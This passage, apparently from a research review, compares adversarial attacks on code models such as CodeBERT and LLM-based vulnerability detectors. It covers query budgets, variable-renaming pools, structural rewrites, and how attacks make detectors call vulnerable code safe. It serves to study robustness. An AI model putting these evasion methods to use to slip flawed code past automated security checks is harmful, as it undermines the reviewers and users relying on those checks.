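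The benchmark paper also contradicts itself here. An example near its beginning gives ALERT a success rate of 60.47% against CodeBERT in code classification, where greedy search reached 49.50%. If that figure is correct, ALERT's average over the three models would be at least 55.8%, even if it only matched greedy search on the other two. The reported average of 47.78% may therefore be too low, and the true gap between seeded and independent combinations may be smaller than 8.3 points.

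### What a combination costs

Beam search used 1.76 times as many queries as greedy search, and genetic search used 6.23 times as many, so running both beam and genetic search in full on every program takes about 8 times as many queries as greedy search.

There is a cheaper way to get the same successes. The attacker can run beam search first and then genetic search only on the programs that are left, about 54% of the total. If genetic search needs its average number of queries for these programs, the cost is

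1.76 + 0.539 × 6.23 ≈ 5.1

times that of greedy search. That is less than genetic search alone, with a success rate nearly seven points higher. The real saving is probably smaller, because programs that survive one attack are likely to need more queries in the next. The order doesn't affect which programs an independent combination breaks, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper method.

A combination also has an advantage over a single attack because it gets two attempts. Running genetic search twice with different random numbers, or for more rounds, might produce part of the rise from 49.28% to 56.10%. Repetition is unlikely to explain all of it, since some pairs gained far more than others. In vulnerability detection, adding beam search to genetic search raised the success rate by 17.6 points, while adding MHM raised it by only 3.6, although beam search and MHM each had success rates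 of about 62%. Repeating genetic search with the same total number of queries as the combination would show how much the difference in method contributes.

### When the attacker sees only the label

In all these experiments, the attacker had the model's confidence scores, which guide both searches. If a detector returns only "vulnerable" or "safe", every failed rewrite gets the same label, so neither search can rank them by how close they came to changing it.

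*Shield broken* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with SVulAttack, which attacks vulnerability detectors based on large language models. SVulAttack replaces the missing scores with estimates based on similarity, and uses them to judge which statements matter most and how confident the model is. It then combines behaviour-preserving rewrites using either greedy or genetic search. The targets included open models, such as Code Llama and the detector LineVul, and closed ones, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.

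With genetic search, SVulAttack succeeded on 49.0% of programs against LineVul. Jiang and colleagues report that this rate is, in relative terms, 150.0% higher than DIP's and 240.3% higher than CODA's, which implies rates of about 19.6% for DIP and 14.4% for CODA. Both are earlier attacks that, like SVulAttack, need only the label.

The result shows that a genetic attack can work without access to confidence scores. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from genetic search, because SVulAttack also has its own way of estimating which changes are promising. To isolate the effect of the search, the greedy and genetic versions would have to be run with the same rewrites, estimates and query budget. This comparison might turn out differently from one that uses real scores. An error in the estimates could lead greedy search to keep a poor rewrite, while genetic search might still have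 a better one in its population. But genetic search would also use the estimates to decide which versions to discard, so the errors could affect it too.

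## How can attacks that use different numbers of queries be compared?

Genetic search usually makes several times as many queries as greedy search, so its success rate depends both on how well it searches and on how many queries it is allowed. Researchers can separate these effects by giving both attacks the same query budget and comparing their success rates at several budgets.

### Success rate at a given budget

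For each eligible program x, let q(x) be its first-success count, the number of queries the attack has used when it first finds an adversarial example. If the attack never finds one, q(x) is infinite. The attack success rate at a budget of B queries per program is then

ASR(B) = |{x ∈ X : q(x) ≤ B}| / |X|

where X is, as before, the set of eligible programs. The ordinary attack success rate is the value of ASR(B) once every attack has finished.

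Duan and colleagues describe a real case from clone detection. Their attack, Strike, fooled the classifier on one program after 152 queries, while the four attacks they compared it with each made between 674 and 2,783 queries and failed. For this program, q(x) is 152 for Strike and infinite for the others.

Here is a made-up example with ten programs. Greedy search succeeds on five of them, after 40, 60, 90, 120 and 200 queries, and stops without success on the other five after 300. Genetic search succeeds on seven, after 150, 300, 500, 700, 900, 1,400 and 2,000 queries, and stops on the other three after 3,200.

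| Query budget per program | Greedy | Genetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 0% |
| 250 | 50% | 10% |
| 500 | 50% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 60% |
| 3,200 | 50% | 70% |

Genetic search has a final success rate of 70%, compared with 50% for greedy search, but this advantage holds only for an attacker who can make at least 1,400 queries per program. At 250 queries greedy search leads by 40 points, and at 1,000 the two are level. Anyone who picks a single budget after seeing the results can make either attack look better, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve of success rate against queries.

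Drawing the curve usually takes no extra queries. If researchers do one long run and log how many queries the attack had made when it first succeeded on each program, they can calculate ASR(B) for every smaller budget. This works for ALERT and MHM because their next step doesn't depend on how many queries remain.

HogVul, the particle-swarm attack by Yang, He and colleagues, needs a separate run for each query budget. Each of its candidates keeps part of its previous direction of movement, and the weight on that direction falls steadily from 1.5 at the start of a run to 0.6 at the end. Halfway through a 20-round run the weight is 1.05, but a ten-round run would already have reached 0.6. The first half of a long run therefore differs from a complete short run and can't be used to measure success at the smaller budget.

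### Averaging the queries

Most papers give one average number of queries per attack instead of a curve, and they don't all calculate it the same way. The table shows the average for the ten programs, calculated by four methods.

| Method | Greedy | Genetic |
|---|---|---|
| Average over successes only | 102 | 850 |
| Average over all programs, using the actual queries | 201 | 1,555 |
| Average over all programs, counting each failure as 3,200 | 1,651 | 1,555 |
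| All queries divided by the number of successes | 402 | 2,221 |

Wen and colleagues record the queries used to generate successful adversarial examples, which corresponds to the first row. The average in that row excludes queries used in failed attacks, and it can rise when an attack improves. If genetic search had stopped at 1,000 queries, its average would have been 510 instead of 850, because it would have failed on the two programs that took the most queries.

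Duan and colleagues divide the total number of queries by the number of programs attacked, as in the second row. This average includes queries from failed attacks, but an attack can still lower it by stopping early on difficult programs.

*GRAPE* (2026), which tests attacks on image classifiers, counts each failure as the full budget. In the example, this makes genetic search look slightly cheaper than greedy search, even though greedy search never used more than 300 queries on a program. The rule makes more sense in *GRAPE*, where every method has the same budget and can keep searching until it runs out. The average also has a direct link to the curve. With failures counted as B queries, it equals

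Σ (1 − ASR(b)), for b = 0 to B − 1,

which is the area above the curve up to B. Two quite different curves can have the same area, so *GRAPE* also plots success rates against the number of queries, using 50 images per dataset and a limit of 2,000.

The last row of the table is useful to someone who needs many adversarial examples and doesn't care which programs they come from, for example to train a hardened model. Someone who wants to hide a vulnerability in one particular function needs ASR(B), which estimates how likely the attack is to succeed within the available budget.

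When a paper gives only a final success rate s and an average μ over all programs, readers can still calculate a minimum for ASR(B). At most a share μ/B of the programs can have used more than B queries, since otherwise the average would exceed μ. Therefore

ASR(B) ≥ s − μ/B.

Against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, Strike succeeded on 98.88% of programs and averaged 1,505 queries. By the formula, its success rate within 5,000 queries must have been at least 68.8%. For 1,000 queries, the formula gives a negative number, which is not a useful lower bound. Lower bounds calculated from published averages are therefore weakest for small query budgets, where greedy search is most likely to be ahead.

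### Equal-budget tests on text classifiers

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison for attacks that replace words in English text. They argued that papers introducing a new search method often also changed the allowed replacements, so readers couldn't tell which change had raised the success rate. They therefore defined three search spaces and ran every method in each. They also modified the genetic and particle-swarm attacks so that crossover obeyed the same constraints as everything else.

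The attacks targeted BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The texts were Yelp reviews, film reviews and pairs of sentences. Yoo and colleagues plotted success rates for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on the Yelp reviews, which are long, and up to 3,000 on the other two datasets.

On both kinds of review, greedy search with an importance ranking often succeeded with few queries. When more queries were allowed, beam search and plain greedy search, which tests every replacement for every remaining word at each step, succeeded more often than it did. The genetic and particle-swarm attacks succeeded less often than the others.

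The choice of baseline matters when comparing attacks. For BERT on Yelp, in the search space based on word embeddings, plain greedy search beat genetic search on both success rate and number of queries. It succeeded on 39.5% of reviews and averaged 810 queries per success, while genetic search succeeded on 37.6% and averaged 5,098. Ranked greedy search succeeded on 33.2% and averaged 187. If genetic search were compared only with ranked greedy search, it would appear that an attacker had to make 27 times as many queries to gain 4.4 points.

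Ranking didn't always save queries. For BERT on the short sentence pairs, in the same search space, ranked greedy search averaged 22 queries per success, with a success rate of 19.3%, while plain greedy search averaged only 7, with a success rate of 19.8%. Ranking takes one query per word, which is a lot for a sentence that needs only a few replacements. ALERT's ranking also takes many queries, so on a program with ten variables that occur four times each, the attack can't succeed within the first 41. A method without a ranking, such as MHM, could therefore be ahead at very small budgets even if ALERT has a higher success rate at larger ones.

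The poor results for genetic search may not hold for code. Yoo and colleagues allowed every method to change each word only once, which prevented genetic search from revising earlier choices, one of its main advantages. Their genetic attack also tests all the replacements for a randomly chosen word and keeps the best, so one new candidate can take many queries, whereas each new candidate in ALERT's genetic stage takes only one.

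### Success per query

Yang, He and colleagues propose a single number for comparing attacks with different query counts. They call it ASR per query (APQ) and define it as

APQ = ASR in percent / average queries per attack.

The description of the measure refers to queries per *successful* attack, while the formula refers to queries per attack. In the ten-program example, averaging queries over only the successful attacks gives greedy search a score of 0.49 and genetic search 0.08. Averaging over all programs gives 0.25 and 0.05.

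HogVul had the highest APQ in six of nine combinations of dataset and victim model. Yang, He and colleagues take this as evidence that HogVul uses its extra queries well, and they present APQ as a fair way to compare attacks with different query budgets. But ratios like APQ favour attacks that stop early. The next table gives APQ, multiplied by 100 for readability, for Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT on Yelp.

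| Search method | ASR | Average queries per success | ASR per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 29.9% | 61 | 49.0 |
| Greedy, ranked by masking | 33.2% | 187 | 17.8 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 4.9 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 0.77 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 0.74 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 0.23 |

Random order has the lowest success rate but the best ratio, 200 times that of particle-swarm search, which has the highest success rate and the worst ratio. An attacker with plenty of queries and one particular review to disguise would still choose particle-swarm search.

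ALERT is an even clearer case because the full attack includes the greedy stage. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the greedy stage made about a third of the full attack's queries but reached 87% of its average success rate, so its ratio of success rate to queries was about two and a half times as high. The full attack is still the stronger one, since it keeps all of the greedy stage's successes and adds more.

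This happens because attacks tend to succeed on easy programs first, leaving mostly hard ones for later queries. Continuing an attack raises the ratio only if the additional queries produce successes at a higher rate than the earlier ones did. In the ten-program example, greedy search would get its best APQ under both readings of the formula by stopping at 120 queries, but it would then succeed on 40% of the programs instead of 50%.

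### Budget tests on code

Comparisons of attacks on code mostly report final success rates and average query counts. Duan and colleagues, for example, ran each earlier attack with its recommended settings and plotted its average success rate against its average number of queries. This gives one point per attack rather than a curve showing how success changes with the number of queries. When they varied Strike's settings in clone detection, going beyond the defaults raised the success rate only slightly, while the number of queries rose two- to fourfold in some cases. Strike's curve may therefore already be nearly flat at its default settings.

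Yang, He and colleagues come closer to an equal-budget test. They ran three attacks on Devign (HogVul, ALERT and DIP, which inserts dead code) with budgets of 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 queries. The table gives the success rate of each attack and the number of programs it covers.

| Query budget | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62.85% of 21 | 58.00% of 25 | 85.65% of 69 |
| 10,000 | 63.33% of 30 | 63.65% of 41 | 85.36% of 142 |
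| 30,000 | 66.05% of 76 | 70.74% of 135 | 88.18% of 436 |

The budget seems to be shared across all the programs, not set for each one. ALERT attacked 21 programs with 5,000 queries, or about 238 per program, and 76 programs with 30,000, or about 395 per program. A larger budget therefore mainly lets the attack try more programs, not many more queries on each. HogVul's success rate also falls slightly between the first two budgets, whereas ASR(B) cannot fall as B grows if the set of runs is fixed.

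These success rates also come from different numbers of programs. ALERT's first rate is based on only 21 programs, and the 95% Wilson interval for 13 successes out of 21 is 41% to 79%.

The test gives a rough idea of how many adversarial examples each attack finds with a fixed total number of queries. With 30,000 queries, ALERT found about 50, DIP about 95 and HogVul about 384. HogVul's lead is large, but the search method isn't the only difference, because HogVul may change control structures as well as names. The same table also gives HogVul an average of 124 queries per successful attack, which is inconsistent with the other figures, since 384 successes would then take about 47,700 queries, far more than the 30,000 allowed.

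### Unequal limits

An attack can also do worse in a comparison because its limit is too low. Yang and colleagues based MHM's limit of 100 rounds on a trial with 5% of the vulnerability test set, or about 137 functions. If CodeBERT's accuracy and MHM's success rate were the same in the trial as in the full test, the trial produced only about 31 successes. Yang and colleagues don't say how many rounds the trial allowed, so a much longer run might have produced many more. They also applied the limit to clone detection and authorship attribution, which the trial didn't cover.

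ALERT's own query limit grows with the number of variables, while MHM's is fixed. The next table compares the most queries each attack can make, assuming that every variable occurs four times and has 30 candidate names, and that MHM tests 30 names per round.

| Variables | ALERT | MHM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 711 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 3,551 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 7,101 | 3,000 |

MHM can make four times as many queries as ALERT on a program with two variables, but less than half as many on one with twenty. MHM's query limit may matter most on programs with many variables, because Du and colleagues found that attacks generally succeed more often on programs with more identifiers. The limit probably doesn't explain why ALERT succeeded more often than MHM, since MHM made about twice as many queries overall.

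Greedy search has a different problem, because it can run out of variables long before it uses up its query budget. In the ten-program example, it stops at 300 queries, and its curve stays flat while genetic search continues to 3,200. An attacker with that budget would use the remaining 2,900 queries, which are enough for nine more greedy searches on each failed program.

Each restart has to change something, such as the order of the variables or the starting names. A random order is reasonable, since it lowered the success rate of beam search only slightly in Wen and colleagues' tests. If each restart has an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each of the five failed programs, the chance of success on each after nine restarts is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Greedy search would then be expected to succeed on about three more programs, for a total of eight, compared with seven for genetic search.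 A 5.5% chance per restart would be enough to match genetic search.

This is a made-up calculation, and restarts might help much less in practice if greedy search keeps choosing the same names. But without such a test, a higher success rate for genetic search at 3,200 queries could simply mean that greedy search stopped too early.

Random search is another useful baseline. It submits random combinations of names and never uses the confidence scores to choose the next one. If a share r of all the rewrites in a program's search space are adversarial examples, the chance of finding at least one in B random draws is

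1 − (1 − r)^B.

If each random draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, random search has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 824 draws and a 96% chance in 3,200. If genetic search does no better than random search with the same query budget and the same candidate names, crossover and selection do not improve the attack.

Wen and colleagues included random search in their benchmark, but it averaged only 824 queries, compared with 24,916 for greedy search and 155,205 for genetic search. In the main comparison, it also seems to have used random strings as replacement names, while the other methods used names from a language model. Their comparison of candidate pools reports random search only with random strings, and those results are identical to the ones in the main comparison. The much lower success rate of random search (26.19%) therefore doesn't show how much the other methods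 gain from guidance.

### Costs that query counts leave out

A query count covers only calls to the victim model. Strike also uses a helper language model to write its structural changes, averaging 5.4 requests per program in clone detection and 3.7 in vulnerability detection. Each request returns ten rewrites of one block of code. Duan and colleagues report these requests separately from the query count but include their duration in the running time.

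How much the helper requests matter depends on the price of each call. Strike averaged 906 queries against CodeBERT in clone detection. If one request to the helper cost as much as 100 queries to the victim, the 5.4 requests would add the equivalent of 540 queries, or about 60% to the cost of the attack. If the attacker runs the helper on their own computer and pays for each query to a remote victim, the requests may hardly matter.

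The choice of helper can also change the query count. Duan and colleagues replaced their usual helper, OpenChat-3.5, with GPT-5 nano and attacked a vulnerability detector based on CodeGPT, another pre-trained code model. The average number of queries fell from 1,409 to 332, and the success rate fell from 98.82% to 91.54%. The same replacement made little difference to either figure against CodeBERT.

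Attacks that only rename variables also require computation that isn't counted as queries to the victim model. For the code-based pool, Wen and colleagues generate up to 500 candidate names per variable and compute an embedding of the whole program for each. Ten variables could therefore require 5,000 embeddings.

Running time includes this work, but it depends on the hardware and the implementation. It can also rank attacks differently than query counts do. In tests by Du and colleagues, StyleTransfer averaged 446 queries per program and MHM 1,614, yet StyleTransfer took 14.72 minutes and MHM only 4.39. Attacks that use fewer queries may also make larger edits. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) presents text attacks that need at most a quarter of the queries of two earlier greedy attacks but have two to four times the perturbation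 rate.

### An unexplained difference between studies

The query counts in Wen and colleagues' benchmark are far higher than in other studies. MHM averaged 177,469 queries there and 1,614 in Du and colleagues' experiments, although both groups stopped it after 100 rounds. Wen and colleagues do not explain the high counts.

The reported averages are also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. An average of 177,469 queries in at most 100 rounds means at least 1,775 per round. Genetic search uses ALERT's settings, which allow 320 children per variable for all but the smallest programs, so a program would need about 485 variables to reach the average of 155,205. Averaging over only the successful attacks doesn't explain such high numbers, since no success should take more queries than the limits allow.

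The ratio between two methods' query counts in the benchmark is still meaningful if the same unknown factor multiplied both. Random search's average of 824 suggests that the factor wasn't the same for every method. But the ratio of 6.2 between genetic and greedy search is at least plausible, because it falls between the ratios from two other studies. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, full ALERT made 2.9 times as many queries as its greedy stage alone, and in Du and colleagues', full ALERT made roughly ten times as many as WIR-Random, the greedy attack with random names.

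## How much of a difference in success rate comes from the allowed rewrites?

The allowed rewrites can determine which of two attacks has the higher success rate. When Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to ALERT's natural names, ALERT's success rate on CodeBERT averaged 39.06%, compared with 24.99% for MHM. When Du and colleagues let MHM use random names, MHM averaged 57.83%, compared with 20.32% for ALERT. The second pair of averages includes code summarisation, which isn't a classification task. Without it, MHM averages 41.5% and ALERT 9.4%.

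Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) and three tasks, with 4,000 test programs per task. They set the number of candidate names to 30 for every renaming attack. The table averages their results over the six classifiers. ACCENT is a greedy attack, and StyleTransfer is their combination of eight structural edits.

| Attack | Allowed rewrites | ASR | Queries |
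|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names | 41.5% | 2,131 |
| ACCENT | Names with embeddings close to the original | 31.3% | 213 |
| WIR-Random | Random names | 25.7% | 265 |
| StyleTransfer | Structural edits only | 9.7% | 456 |
| ALERT | Names that fit the context | 9.4% | 2,586 |

Du and colleagues' averages give little support to their conclusion that attacks with higher success rates often need more queries. Over all three tasks, ALERT made the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate. The rank correlation between queries and success across the five attacks, which can run from −1 to 1, is −0.1. Failed attacks also use up queries, because an attack stops when it succeeds and otherwise continues to its limit. Against CodeBERT, ALERT averaged 566 queries in code summarisation, where it succeeded 48.58% of the time, and 2,719 in vulnerability detection, where it succeeded 4.23% of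 the time.

The names may not explain the whole reversal between MHM and ALERT. Both studies attacked CodeBERT on the same selection of clone detection data, but ALERT's success rate was 27.79% in one and 14.48% in the other, even though Du and colleagues kept its original settings. Each group fine-tuned its own victim model, and this or some detail of the code must also have affected the results.

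WIR-Random is a cleaner comparison because it is close to ALERT's greedy stage but uses random names. It had a higher success rate than the full ALERT attack on all six classifiers, by an average of 16 points, with about a tenth of the queries. If the names made no difference, it should have done worse, because it resembles only part of that attack.

Random names could be more effective for two reasons. Yang and colleagues point out that a model splits a long name such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` into many pieces, so one renaming can change a lot of the input. Du and colleagues suggest that unnatural names produce programs unlike anything in the training data, on which models tend to be less reliable.

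### Changing only the names

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of names directly by running the same search methods with token-based candidates, code-based candidates and random strings of characters. For a parameter called `pic`, their examples are `pc` (token-based), `pics` (code-based) and `IXSfZ` (random). The table gives average success rates over three models and four tasks.

| Search method | Random strings | Token-based | Code-based |
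|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.68% | 45.14% | 50.98% |
| Beam, width 2 | 47.09% | 46.10% | 52.32% |
| Genetic | 53.22% | 49.28% | 53.52% |
| MHM | 45.60% | 38.00% | 37.16% |
| CodeAttack, renaming only | 23.56% | 46.03% | 50.37% |

The choice of names also changes how the search methods compare. MHM matches greedy search when both use random strings, but it falls 7 points behind with token-based names and 14 points behind with code-based ones. In a benchmark that used only random strings, greedy search would appear to have no advantage over MHM.

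CodeAttack does badly with random strings because it rejects programs that differ too much from the original. In authorship attribution, its success rate was 17.11% with random strings and 60.03% with code-based names, the largest gap in the experiment.

With greedy search, switching from token-based to code-based names raises the success rate by 5.8 points, more than the 4.1 points gained by switching from greedy to genetic search with token-based names. But the code-based pool can be three times as large, so some of the 5.8 points may come from having more names to try.

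The averages for greedy search hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Random strings | Token-based | Code-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.61% | 52.07% | 62.83% |
| Clone detection | 3.72% | 15.16% | 11.77% |
| Code classification | 58.98% | 52.15% | 63.19% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.41% | 61.19% | 66.14% |

In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, random strings work better than token-based names in code classification and vulnerability detection, but they hardly work in clone detection, where MHM with random strings has a success rate of 3.73%. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues' results, in which MHM with random names fooled clone detectors on 44% to 47% of programs.

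"Random" may mean different things in the two studies. The original MHM draws from a fixed collection of variable names, and Du and colleagues say they changed little in the attacks' code. A clone detector that compares what two methods do might ignore a meaningless string such as `IXSfZ` but be misled by a name from another program, which can suggest that the code does something else. Neither study tested this explanation.

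### Do the names look natural?

Success rates for random names matter less if any reader can spot the attack. Wen and colleagues asked three experienced developers to rate rewritten programs from the authorship task as unnatural, hard to judge or natural, and converted the ratings into a detection rate. Depending on the judge, the detection rate was 97% to 100% for random strings, 21% to 35% for code-based names and 6% to 10% for token-based names. Code-based names had a higher success rate than token-based names, but the judges found them suspicious about three and a half times as often.

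The programmers in Yang and colleagues' study also preferred names that fit the context, rating ALERT's names close to 4 out of 5 and MHM's about 2. The sample included only short functions, of up to 200 tokens, on which all the attacks had succeeded.

GPT-4 gave much lower ratings than the human raters when *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used it to score more than 50,000 adversarial examples on a five-point scale. ALERT averaged 1.94, BeamAttack 2.33, WIR-Random 1.18 and MHM 1.16. Like the human raters, GPT-4 rated ALERT's names as more natural than MHM's, but it rated most of ALERT's names as unnatural too. The two studies used different programs and questions. Yang and colleagues highlighted the renamed variables and asked whether the new names looked natural and kept the original meaning, while *Evaluate-and-Purify* instructed GPT-4 to consider how well each identifier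 matched its role in the program.

The ranking of the attacks can change again if they must also produce natural code. The next table combines Du and colleagues' success rates against CodeBERT in clone detection with the share of successful rewrites that GPT-4 rated at least 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

| Attack | ASR | Scored 3 or more | ASR counting only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 47.13% | 0.42% | 0.2% |
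| WIR-Random | 35.00% | 0.89% | 0.3% |
| BeamAttack | 22.43% | 14.12% | 3.2% |
| ALERT | 14.48% | 7.96% | 1.2% |

MHM falls from first place to last. The figures in the last column are rough, because the two groups ran the attacks separately and GPT-4's judgments were strict. They may also be too low, since an attack that stopped at a successful but unnatural rewrite might have found a natural one if it had continued.

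### BeamAttack and ALERT

BeamAttack and ALERT both take their names from a masked language model, so comparing them should reveal more about the search. BeamAttack's lead in Du and colleagues' 18 settings averages about 4.5 points. (The improvement of 20.85% that they report must be relative, because ALERT's 18 rates average only 21.5%.)

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because BeamAttack updates its candidate names as it goes and so can reach programs outside ALERT's search space. A fairer test would give both attacks a fixed pool of names or let both update it.

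The result also depends on the experiment. Duan and colleagues ran ALERT and BeamAttack with their default settings against CodeGPT in clone detection. ALERT succeeded on 12.49% of programs and BeamAttack on 9.62%.

### Limiting the number of edits

An edit budget limits how much an attack may change one program. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) defines an early version, an attacker who may apply a sequence of k rewrites from a fixed set. For renaming, suppose that a program has m variables with T candidate names each, and that the attack may rename at most k of them. The search space then contains

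Σ C(m, j) × T^j, for j = 1 to k

rewrites, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j variables. With ten variables and 30 names each, this gives 300 rewrites for a budget of one, 40,800 for two and about 3.3 million for three. Without a budget there are about 8 × 10^14. With a budget of one, an attack can test the entire search space in 300 queries, so the choice of search method affects only how soon it succeeds.

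Du and colleagues limited MHM and WIR-Random to renaming one or three identifiers, all from the same type of statement. The table shows their success rates against CodeBERT in clone detection.

| Identifiers in | MHM, one | MHM, three | WIR-Random, one | WIR-Random, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` statements | 16.11% | 26.05% | 3.08% | 14.29% |
| `if` statements | 15.07% | 23.37% | 3.00% | 11.42% |
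| `try` statements | 13.78% | 23.89% | 2.30% | 12.77% |
| `return` statements | 11.08% | 11.26% | 1.83% | 2.08% |

Raising the budget from one to three adds 8 to 11 points in the first three rows and almost nothing in the last. A `return` statement often contains only one identifier the attack can rename, which would leave the rest of the budget unused. The gap between MHM and WIR-Random is probably due in part to how many names they test. WIR-Random tries 30 names for an identifier, while MHM has 100 rounds to find one that works.

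An attack's success rate can depend more on which names it may use than on how many variables it may rename. In vulnerability detection, MHM succeeded on 12.38% of programs by renaming a single identifier in an `if` statement. ALERT, which could rename every local variable, succeeded on 4.23%. The comparison isn't exact, because MHM's rate covers only programs with `if` statements.

Published measures of edit size can mislead if they include failed attacks, because an attack that fails more often can then appear to make smaller edits. Du and colleagues report that ALERT changed 0.05% of identifiers when attacking CodeBERT on a Java version of the Juliet test suite. That is one identifier in 2,000, but every successful attack renames at least one, and few functions have anywhere near 2,000 identifiers. The average must therefore include programs that ALERT left unchanged because its attack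 failed.

### Adding structural changes

Structural rewrites let an attack change more than names, but their effect depends strongly on the task. In vulnerability detection, StyleTransfer succeeded on 9.04% to 25.58% of programs. Its rate against CodeBERT was 21.97%, compared with 4.23% for ALERT. In clone detection, StyleTransfer succeeded on less than 1% of programs. Du and colleagues suspect that clone detectors learn to ignore such changes, because real clones often differ by added, deleted or reordered code.

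Strike combines structural changes with renaming, which allows a more direct comparison. Duan and colleagues removed each part in turn and averaged the success rates over clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation.

| Model | Full attack | Without structural changes | Without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% |
| CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% |
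| CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% |

Removing the structural changes lowers the success rate by 13 to 16 percentage points, and removing the renaming lowers it by 27 to 48. Each shortened attack also omits the queries that the removed part would have used, so the drops are not due to the missing rewrites alone.

These figures also help explain Strike's lead over ALERT. On CodeGPT, ALERT averaged 38.3% over the same three tasks, 27.6 points below the full version of Strike. Without structural changes, Strike is still 14.9 points ahead, so more than half of its lead remains when both attacks only rename identifiers. The two attacks get their new names from different sources. Strike samples 256 other programs, keeps the 32 least similar to the one under attack, and picks the names in them that most resemble the original. It also renames functions, whereas ALERT renames only local variables.

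CODA also combines the two kinds of rewrite, but takes its code structures and names from programs with a different label. In clone detection, its success rate averaged 24.55%, compared with 35.50% for Strike. In vulnerability detection, CODA averaged 93.32%, Strike 98.54% and ALERT a reported 61.10%, although ALERT's three individual rates average 63.10%. Duan and colleagues ran the earlier attacks with their recommended settings, so the attacks differed in names, structural changes and query limits at once.

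It is also uncertain which dataset Strike's vulnerability results describe. Duan and colleagues say they used the C programs in Juliet, but the sizes of their training, validation and test sets (21,854, 2,732 and 2,732) are exactly those that Yang and colleagues give for Devign. CodeBERT's accuracy is also the same in both papers, at 63.76%. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Duan and colleagues don't explain it. ALERT's success rate of 50.49% against CodeBERT is also close to the 53.62% that Yang and colleagues measured on Devign, whereas Du and colleagues recorded only 0.14% on the Java version of Juliet.

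Results for the same structural attack vary widely between studies. DIP, which inserts dead code, succeeded on 70.74% of programs in the largest HogVul test and on about 19.6% in the SVulAttack experiments. CODA's success rate averaged 93.32% in Duan and colleagues' vulnerability tests and 16.64% in those Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AdvCodeGen*.

### Letting a language model rewrite the code

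Jung and colleagues propose AdvCodeGen, an attack that uses GPT-4o mini to apply up to four rewrites in a row, chosen from 19 rules. The rules cover control structures, nesting, names and types, and operators. The researchers tested the attack on six models and two datasets, Devign and BigVul; BigVul contains C and C++ functions linked to publicly reported vulnerabilities. They counted only attacks on vulnerable functions, and an attack succeeded if the detector labelled the rewritten function as safe.

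AdvCodeGen's success rate averaged 51.18%, compared with 16.09% for ALERT, 16.64% for CODA and 11% to 15% for two other attacks. Jung and colleagues allowed the earlier attacks up to 40 steps, a limit they took from previous work. They chose four steps for AdvCodeGen because four of its steps change about as many tokens (a median of 38) as 40 steps of the earlier attacks. But they also limited the earlier attacks to five candidates per token, while ALERT normally uses 30 per occurrence. For a program with ten variables, reducing each pool from 30 names to five shrinks the search space from about 8 × 10^14 rewrites to about 60 million.

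AdvCodeGen, which allows the broader set of rewrites, didn't always have the higher success rate. Against GraphCodeBERT on BigVul, it succeeded on 14.37% of functions and ALERT on 52.07%. Jung and colleagues suggest that GraphCodeBERT's use of data flow makes it less sensitive to structure and more sensitive to names. For CodeBERT on Devign, the paper gives AdvCodeGen's success rate as 29.15% in one table and 18.88% in another. The published average of 51.18% is consistent with the lower figure, which would put AdvCodeGen below ALERT's 22.22%.

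Some of AdvCodeGen's success may come from the language model rather than the rules. As a baseline, Jung and colleagues asked the model to transform the code without mentioning an attack, and this fooled the detectors 33.94% of the time. Against CodeBERT on BigVul, the baseline reached 48.40%, and the rule that only adds brackets reached 49.64%. Brackets alone seem unlikely to have such a large effect. The model may also have changed the code's formatting or wording, or even repaired the vulnerability, in which case "safe" would be the correct answer.

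### Checking that behaviour stays the same

If an attack has a success rate of s and a share v of its successful rewrites preserve behaviour, discarding the others leaves a rate of

s × v.

The attack could do better than this if it checked behaviour during the search, because it could continue after an invalid success and might find a valid one.

For the text attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on code, discarding invalid programs lowers the success rate from 92.5% to about 10%.

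Excluding rewrites that changed a program's behavior lowers Strike's success rate only slightly. Duan and colleagues put the rewritten functions back into their Juliet source files, then compiled and ran them. A vulnerable program had to produce the same type of runtime error as before, and a safe one had to finish normally with the same output. For CodeBERT, 98.61% of the rewrites passed, and counting only successes that passed lowered the success rate from 98.82% to 97.57%. The rate fell by 1.1 points for CodeGPT and 1.5 points for CodeT5.

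About 12% of the eligible functions are missing from this test because Duan and colleagues couldn't run them or get a reliable result. If none of the missing functions counted as a success, the success rate for CodeBERT would be 86%. The unexplained match with Devign affects this test too, since the test's 1,742 eligible functions are 63.76% of 2,732.

BigVul and Devign have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues instead checked whether AdvCodeGen's rules preserved behaviour on 160 C++ solutions to programming problems that came with tests. All 160 still passed after one rewrite, and 149 (93%) after four. If the same share of the successful attacks were valid, AdvCodeGen's average success rate would fall from 51.18% to 47.7%. If all the invalid rewrites had been among the successes, it would fall to 44.3%. Functions from large projects may be harder to rewrite safely than these short programs,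 so the true correction could be larger.

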